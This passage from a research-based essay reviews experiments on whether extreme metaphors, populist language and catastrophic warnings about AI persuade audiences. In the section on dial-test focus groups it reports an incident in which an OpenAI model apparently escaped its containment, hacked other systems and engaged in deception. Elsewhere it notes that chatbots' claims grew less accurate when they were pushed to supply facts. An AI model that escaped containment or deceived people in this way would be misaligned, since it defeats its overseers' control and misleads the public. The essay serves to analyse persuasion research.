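This loss was largest among voters who felt only loosely attached to their party, and it shrank as attachment grew. That is plausible, since loyal supporters have more reason to forgive a politician's language. But only the first number in the multiplication comes from random assignment, while the second is a correlation. Participants rated the statement after judging the politician and the policy, so someone who disliked the politician for another reason might then have called the statement extreme. The direct test of whether the metaphors affected strong and weak supporters differently found no difference.

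The robbery metaphors probably gained nothing among people who already wanted stricter asylum rules, and might have lost a little among the less committed. One reason is that voters rated the plain wording as more fitting than the metaphor, by about 84 points to 73, even though nearly all of them agreed with the policy.

### The people against the elite

Populist politicians also describe politics as a struggle between decent ordinary people and a corrupt elite. This is not an analogy, but like an extreme analogy it suggests that the other side is wicked, when it may only be wrong. In March 2022 YouGov presented such language to 8,890 British adults, a far larger sample than in any of the experiments on metaphor.

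Respondents first gave their opinion on one of nine issues, ranging from foreign aid to an undersea electricity cable to Iceland. They then read a profile of an invented candidate with no party and said how much they would like to vote for that kind of person. Next, the candidate argued for or against the policy. Half read a plain argument, and the others read one that praised the British people and attacked politicians or officials in words such as "useless" and "out-of-touch". Everyone then answered the opening questions again.

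On average, the populist and plain arguments changed people's views on the issue equally. But the populist argument moved opinion more than the plain one among respondents who had liked the candidate from the start, and less among those who had not. The researchers could not assign people to like a candidate, so some other difference between the two groups might explain the split. Still, the split is remarkable because the preference was slight, formed from a photograph and a few lines of biography.

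Populist language also reduced support for the candidate by about 0.06 standard deviations on average. The loss came from people who didn't share the populist view of politics, as measured by three questions at the start. People who held that view strongly didn't penalise the candidate, but the researchers couldn't establish that this group rewarded the candidate either. This large experiment therefore suggests that populist language may lead friendly listeners to accept more of the argument, but doesn't clearly improve the speaker's standing with anyone.

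Experiments the size of Hart's have almost no chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.06 standard deviations. The Dutch losses among voters who opposed the populist parties were several times larger. One likely reason is that attacking "out-of-touch" officials is ordinary political talk, whereas calling refugees a gang of thieves accuses people who may have done nothing wrong.

### Why people recoil

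Hart thinks that voters who want strict border controls cool towards a politician who demands them in extreme metaphors because they notice the metaphors. Earlier researchers had found that people hardly ever mention a metaphor when asked what influenced their judgement, which suggests that ordinary metaphors pass unnoticed. When Hart asked the same question, 22 per cent of those who had read about immigrants as swarms or armies said the article's negative language had influenced them, compared with 2 per cent of those who had read the plain version. The animal metaphors drew more of these complaints than the military ones. One reader wrote of immigrants that "they are PEOPLE and they do not 'swarm'". Another said that the aggressive tone had, if anything, made them more sympathetic.

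Hart measured whether people noticed the wording, but only by asking them afterwards. He did not report whether the people who complained about it were the ones who gave less hostile answers. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether noticing the wording caused the backfire or the text caused each separately.

Moral disgust is another possible explanation, and it can work in either direction. Utych's readers felt disgust toward immigrants, which served the writer's purpose, while the Flemish students felt it toward the modern far right. Neither Hart nor the Dutch researchers asked participants whether the speaker disgusted them, though the Dutch researchers did ask about anger, fear and sadness. Metaphors increased all three among voters who did not support populist parties, but the researchers did not ask whom those voters were angry with. Among the 410 populist supporters, the metaphors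 had no detectable effect on emotions, so if those voters were put off at all, a calmer judgement about the wording is a better explanation than outrage.

Extreme language may also put people off because they don't want to be taken for the kind of person who uses it. A voter can want fewer asylum seekers and still not want to be associated with someone who calls them thieves. This would explain why weakly attached supporters are the ones at risk of being put off, since loyal ones have already accepted the label. None of the metaphor experiments measured this motive directly, and the best evidence for it comes from research on protest. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) found that when activists used extreme tactics such as blocking roads or damaging property, observers judged them immoral, identified with them less and supported their movement less.

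If people recoil because they notice a trick, a speaker could help by openly giving the reasons for the comparison, but adding reasons may do little if they recoil because they don't want to be associated with the speaker. Most of the metaphors in these experiments degrade a vulnerable group, whereas comparing AI models to hydrogen bombs degrades nobody. The witness who made that comparison might escape some of the backlash, though an opponent who called the witness a murderer for delaying new medicines would run a greater risk of it.

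### Attention from friends and enemies

Extreme language could still be worth using despite its drawbacks if it reaches many more people. Mendelsohn and Budak examined 400,000 American tweets about immigration from 2018 and 2019. They scored every tweet for each of seven comparisons, including water, war, vermin and parasites. The scores combined a language model's judgments about which words were metaphorical with a measure of how closely each tweet resembled example sentences. They then tested whether tweets with higher scores got more retweets, allowing for factors such as the author's number of followers.

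Tweets that likened immigrants to animals, vermin or parasites were shared more, and surprisingly this link was strongest for liberal authors. Comparisons with water were associated with more sharing for conservatives and less for liberals, and comparisons with commodities were associated with fewer favourites.

This may be partly because liberals were often using the language to attack it. Mendelsohn and Budak read the 25 highest-scoring liberal tweets for each comparison. Some quoted conservative politicians' talk of rats or an infestation to condemn it. Others protested that the authorities were hunting and caging migrants like animals. A few directed the insult at the other side, for example by calling Melania Trump a tick. A politician who calls migrants vermin may therefore become well known largely because opponents repeat the remark to condemn it.

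Mendelsohn and Budak do not claim that the metaphors caused the sharing. Angry people may use vivid language about immigration and also write about the events that everyone is sharing that day. The data also show how often people shared a tweet, but not who they were or what they thought of it. This publicity helps a speaker whose main problem is that few people have heard of the issue. It helps much less when most of the new listeners first hear of the issue through a row about the speaker's manners, as Archbishop Welby found in Glasgow.

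### Do committed supporters act on it?

Strong language might also lead supporters to do more without changing their opinions. Someone who already complains about a policy could join a march against it because a speaker called it tyranny. Hart acknowledges that extreme metaphors may mobilise people with far-right sympathies, whom his sample probably missed.

The experiments on immigration and populism can't show whether extreme language moves people to act, because they measured attitudes and stated willingness to vote for somebody, not marches, donations or votes. The Dutch populists who felt most attached to their party were unmoved, but most of them were already close to certain to vote for it. Researchers can't infer action from opinion either, because in the conversations about petitions that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, the people whose opinions changed were largely not the people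 whose actions changed. The German survey about Covid rules also couldn't show whether the Nazi comparison made anyone readier to protest.

Whether rallying supporters is worth putting others off depends on what the speaker needs. An organiser who wants 500 people outside a ministry can succeed even after annoying several thousand who would never have come. A witness who needs to persuade a majority of a committee probably can't risk losing its undecided members.

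### Making moderates look reasonable

An extreme speaker might instead help more moderate speakers on the same side. If one witness tells a committee that publishing AI models is like handing out hydrogen bombs, and the next asks only for safety tests before release, the second may sound more sensible than if the first had not testified. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank, and they have long disagreed about whether it helps the moderates by contrast or damages their reputation by association.

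*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments, with 2,772 people in all, on how a radical group affects support for a moderate one. In the first, participants read about an animal rights group that had either moderate demands, such as better conditions on farms, or a radical one, a complete end to eating animals. The group also used either peaceful marches or radical tactics, such as blocking traffic and dousing delivery trucks in animal blood. All participants then read the same description of a second group, which held peaceful demonstrations.

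Average support for the peaceful group was 5.25 when the first group had used radical tactics and 5.01 when it had not. Participants also saw the peaceful group's tactics as less radical and identified with it more. In a second experiment, on the climate movement, support rose from 69.3 to 73.2 on a longer scale. Both gains are about 0.14 standard deviations. People in the climate experiment also said they were more willing to sign the peaceful group's petition or attend its events, averaging 53.1 against 48.9.

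In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the radical group from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the gain they produced for the peaceful group. Radical demands reduced the radical group's support even more, from 4.46 to 2.53, and had no detectable effect on support for the peaceful group.

This makes it hard to predict the effect of an extreme analogy, which is neither a tactic like blocking a road nor a demand, and which Simpson and colleagues did not test. The next witness may gain slightly if listeners react to the hydrogen bomb remark as they would to a disruptive protest, but may gain nothing if they treat it as a sign of what the first witness wants. Simpson and colleagues also point out that their design favoured contrast, because participants read about the two groups back to back. Over a longer time, people might forget which group did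 what and blame the whole movement.

Later research supports the general pattern but suggests that the moderates' gain is fragile. *The Radical Flank* (2024), on environmental protest, also found that moderates gained support by contrast while radicals lost it, and that the strength of the support depended on how much people already sympathised with the cause. Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support*, a summary for animal advocates, describes an experiment in which the radicals again lost support but the moderates' gain was not statistically significant. Participants had been told that the two groups used to be one and had split. This is limited evidence, but it fits the idea that moderates benefit only if the audience sees them as separate from the radicals. Two witnesses from the same organisation, or one witness who makes an extreme comparison and then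 a modest request, would probably have more trouble benefiting from the contrast.

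## What has been tested on AI and technology questions?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on the hydrogen bomb remark or any other extreme comparison used in arguments about AI. Such an experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could give people the remark, a plain sentence about weights, or neither, then ask for their views on the bill and the witness. Researchers have tested warnings that AI could end humanity, talk of a race with China, and moral objections to particular technologies. The results are direct evidence of how people respond to arguments about AI, but we can only infer from them how people respond to extreme analogies.

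### Headlines about the end of humanity

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. One group read five news headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a single style so that they would differ only in subject.

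The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Compared with reading nothing, they raised ratings by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, slightly more than the president gained by citing history. On a ten-point scale the gain was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

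Critics say extinction warnings distract people from the harms AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of this. Present harms worried people more than extinction did, whichever headlines they had read. A few headlines can make people think AI is more dangerous, but the article's main text doesn't report whether they changed support for AI policies or willingness to sign a petition, though the researchers measured both.

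A headline about extinction is as grave as any extreme analogy, but it doesn't compare AI to anything else. Because readers have no comparison to find insulting, the experiments can't show whether people would react to one as the engineer did.

Longer arguments may move people further, at least those who choose to listen. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report the views of 89 audience members. Asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, they gave a median answer of 50 per cent before the event and 70 per cent after it.

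The median overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and it could only jump from one range to the next. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The movement came mainly from newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate and none raised it.

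Everyone had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, there was no comparison group, and one of the two researchers gave the talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may also have felt some pressure to agree afterward. Still, an hour of argument and questions evidently had more effect on newcomers than on people who already knew the arguments.

The same survey asked whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, which sets AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement went from 93 to 96 per cent. In a 2023 poll, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the same statement. We can't tell how much the mention of nuclear war contributes to these figures, because the surveys Kestin and Soares describe all used the full wording. An experiment could test this cheaply by asking half the sample about a version without it.

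### A real incident instead of an analogy

Who gives the warning may also matter. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 where participants reacted moment by moment to scripts about AI risk. The first script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

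Before the second round, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and engaged in deception. The second script told that story and left out the three executives. Engagious reports that the script had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that participants stopped treating catastrophe as far-fetched. Many brought up films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* without being prompted.

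This is weak evidence, because the firm gives no scores and doesn't say how many people took part or who paid. It also changed other parts of the script. For example, the second version admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have helped. But the result makes sense, because a speaker who can describe what an AI system did doesn't need to convince anyone that AI is like something else.

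### Can extinction warnings build a movement?

Some campaigners who fear an AI catastrophe have concluded that they should talk to the public about other issues. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that building a popular movement around extinction would be difficult and perhaps counterproductive. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State, and want the public to press for laws that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

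An October 2025 survey tested 18 short messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, repeating this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Extinction came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth. Messages linking AI to weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. That is mildly encouraging for the witness, whose remark is also about weapons.

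The test measured preferences, and a message that ranks last may still change minds, as the headlines in the Hoes and Gilardi experiments did. But Blumenau and Lauderdale found that ratings tend to predict persuasion, so the test is decent evidence that the extinction messages were weaker than the ones about jobs. It can't show that the extinction messages had no effect or did harm, because it had no control group that saw no message. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for the whole mental health theme.

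Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result with three ideas from psychology: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to things that don't touch their own lives. They concede that they have no experimental evidence that any of these shapes how people react to AI. The first idea comes from terror management theory, which holds that people who are reminded of death cling harder to what they already believe. In a project published in 2022, 21 laboratories repeated one of the theory's classic experiments and couldn't reproduce the effect.

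By contrast, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) pooled 127 articles on messages that try to frighten people, often about their health, and found that such messages generally worked. They worked better when they also told people what they could do. Applying these findings to AI is also an inference from other subjects, and regulating AI is much harder to picture than quitting smoking. But this research is at least as relevant as the research on death, and it suggests that an advocate who warns of catastrophe should immediately name a remedy.

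*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is a counterexample to the paper's own argument. The paper lists it among the films that mobilised the public, and explains in a footnote that viewers in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If that explanation is right, people can respond to the prospect of mass death when they can picture it. That weakens the case against talking about catastrophe. It also gives a possible reason to compare AI to nuclear weapons, since the comparison could lend AI images that it doesn't have, though nobody has tested whether it does.

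Trippenbach and colleagues also point out that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite years of prominent warnings, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025 alongside news stories about suicides linked to chatbots. Searches reflect curiosity more than opinion, since a warning can convince people who never search for the phrase. The paper supports starting with jobs and children better than it supports avoiding the topic of extinction. An advocate can start with jobs and children and still discuss extinction. The script that did well for Engagious began with jobs and harm to children before it came to catastrophe.

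### The race with China and the killer robots

"Arms race" is a common historical analogy for AI competition. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe told everyone that analysts thought an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then read an article urging the United States to stay ahead, some read that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and some read an appeal to common humanity. Only the warning of war had a clear effect, reducing agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. Because every participant read about an arms race, the experiment compares lessons people might draw from the analogy and can't show the effect of the analogy itself.

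Polls suggest that the race argument doesn't easily overcome support for rules. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 most American voters preferred stricter rules for AI even if this meant ceding the lead to China. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters, but more of them supported it than opposed it. However, a poll question that mentions China once is much milder than a campaign that keeps talking about the Manhattan Project. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups also worried that China would ignore any limits.

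The label "killer robots" comes closer to an extreme comparison. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, reports a 2015 experiment in which American support for autonomous weapons was 61 per cent when the text presented them as protecting US soldiers and working better than the alternatives, and 41 per cent when it presented them as offensive and no better. Support also rose when people read that other countries were developing such weapons. The texts differed in what the weapons would do and for whom, so the 20-point gap reflects different facts, not different names for the same thing. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) says most debate about military AI has centred on autonomous weapons, although armed forces can also use AI for logistics, surveillance and cyber operations.

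Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter (2018) found that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The link was stronger when keen fans of popular culture were reminded of it before answering the questions. The link alone doesn't show that the films changed opinions, because people who already dislike such weapons might watch different films, but the researchers controlled the reminder. Of all these experiments, this one is probably the nearest to testing an extreme comparison about AI, though its source case is fictional rather than historical.

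### The pictures people already have

People can come up with comparisons for AI without an advocate supplying them. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked nearly 13,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like...". They sorted 10,629 of the 11,790 usable answers into 20 main groups, including tools, brains, thieves and gods. Over that period, the answers grew warmer and made AI sound more human.

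People's metaphors for AI predicted how much they trusted it and how willing they were to use it, accounting for about a fifth of the differences between people. Those who called it a thief trusted it less. But people chose their own metaphors, so, as with the household budget, their opinion may have come before the metaphor. Cheng and colleagues asked about trust and use, not about laws.

*UK Compass* reports on a December 2025 survey by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, with data collected by YouGov, that asked 2,911 British adults a similar question. About 24 per cent described AI as a brain, a mind or a body, and 22 per cent as a machine. Another 11 per cent described it as something supernatural or from science fiction, such as *The Terminator*. Only 2 per cent spoke of war, and hardly anyone spoke of a race. By contrast, in a smaller collection of remarks by politicians, executives and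 other elite speakers, journeys were the most common comparison, at about 19 per cent, and races accounted for about 6 per cent.

The report advises persuaders to begin with the public's metaphors, on the grounds that politicians' metaphors never reach the public. Its survey doesn't support that advice, because people can be persuaded by a comparison they would never have thought of, such as Thomson's violinist. The survey does show which comparisons will sound familiar. About one Briton in nine already pictures AI as a monster, so a comparison with catastrophe may seem ordinary to them, while the 8 per cent who describe AI as fake will probably find it absurd.

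### Moral arguments and the cost to compromise

Extreme analogies often turn a practical question into a moral one, and researchers have directly tested moral objections to technology. Rabia Kodapanakkal and colleagues (2022) ran three experiments on 4,756 American adults, using messages against crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Some people read a moral objection, others a practical one, and others a control message.

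Both moral and practical objections turned people against the technologies. The moral objections also made people more likely to see their own view as a matter of right and wrong, while the practical ones made them less likely to. People who had read the moral objections were then less willing to compromise, both in what they said and in what they did. Anger and disgust seemed to drive the increase in seeing the issue as moral, and thoughts about cost seemed to drive the decrease, though the researchers describe that part of the analysis as exploratory.

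A lower price will win over someone who thinks a hiring algorithm is too expensive, but not someone who thinks it is wrong for a machine to judge people. Legislators can compromise on the details of a licensing bill, such as how powerful a model must be before it needs a licence, how long the agency may take to decide, and whether universities are exempt, as long as both sides think they are weighing safety against convenience. Compromise becomes much harder if one side believes that releasing weights is like handing out bombs and the other that delaying AI is murder, because people don't want to bargain over killing. A witness who makes such a comparison might win a vote but make the next bill harder to pass.

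The objections in these experiments were ordinary moral arguments that didn't mention slavery or the Holocaust. Extreme comparisons might moralise opinion more strongly, or listeners might dismiss them. Refusing to compromise can be right, as it was for abolitionists who would not bargain over slavery. But speakers should encourage that refusal only if they are sure that what they oppose is wrong and not just risky.

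### Chatbots that tried eight ways to persuade

The largest experiments on persuasive strategies used AI as the persuader and covered British politics in general. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had AI models discuss 707 issues with 76,977 British adults in more than 91,000 conversations. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies, which included telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, supplying facts and evidence, and simply being as persuasive as possible. None of the strategies called for analogies.

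Supplying information worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction. Recasting the argument in moral terms did worse than the simple instruction. Strategies that led a model to make more factual claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim, but the claims also became less reliable. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other strategies. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because telling a model to make things up gave no detectable advantage.

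*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same information instruction on newer models. The study, funded by the foundation Coefficient Giving, had 19,145 American participants discuss the minimum wage or college fees for illegal immigrants. On average, the information instruction worked no better than a plain instruction to persuade, but results varied by model. In the second of the two experiments, the information instruction raised the share of people Claude Sonnet 4.5 won over from about 17% to 20%, but cut GPT-5's share from about 20% to 11%.

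So giving people facts doesn't always work, even when a chatbot does it. Chen and colleagues also had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations for the tactics used. Opinions changed less in conversations where the chatbot rebutted the user's position, and more in those where it suggested an action, such as calling a representative. The chatbot may have argued most with people who were never going to agree, so this doesn't prove that rebuttal backfires. But the result fits what people say about speakers who reply "that's like saying...".

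These results apply only indirectly to a witness. A chatbot talks to one person for several minutes and can answer each doubt as it arises, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation persuaded 41 to 52 per cent more than a written message from the same model. A witness speaks once, to a whole committee, in front of opponents. The trials still suggest that a witness who has facts about what a model can do should spend most of the five minutes on them.

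### How many people are left to persuade?

Large majorities already want AI regulated. In the British survey, 85 per cent said the country needed stronger laws to make AI safe and secure. The president's historical comparisons raised support for his strategy by 7.4 points. To have the same effect here, an extreme analogy would have to persuade about half of the remaining 15 per cent. When support is already this high, an experiment may show no effect even from a good argument.

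Support for AI regulation is broad in other countries too. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical regulatory proposals. Proposals that put safety first were 12 points more likely to be chosen than those that put innovation first, and even the less popular designs scored above the middle of the scale. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, reports in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that American voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative it offered them. Many American voters are already worried about AI. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *the artificial politics of artificial intelligence*, 36 per cent call it a big threat and another 35 per cent call it concerning.

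There is more room to persuade people on narrower questions. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans about building data centres in their area, 49 per cent were opposed, 21 per cent in favour and 30 per cent neutral. Few voters can have a settled view on licensing model weights either. They may like the idea of safety laws and still reject a licensing law after hearing the engineer.

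People could also be persuaded to care more about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues found that the public ranked it below war, climate change, unemployment and mental health as a problem, although most people say they want it regulated when asked. An extreme comparison that gets into the news might raise AI's ranking without changing anyone's mind about it, provided the coverage is about AI and not the comparison.

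Many of the remaining doubts are about government. In the British survey, 80 per cent distrusted the government's ability to control AI. Conservatives in the Engagious groups accepted particular rules more readily than "more regulation" because they mistrusted bureaucracy. One liberal woman asked who was regulating the regulators. Most of these people already believe AI is dangerous, so comparing it with hydrogen bombs doesn't address their question, which is whether the licensing agency would be any good.
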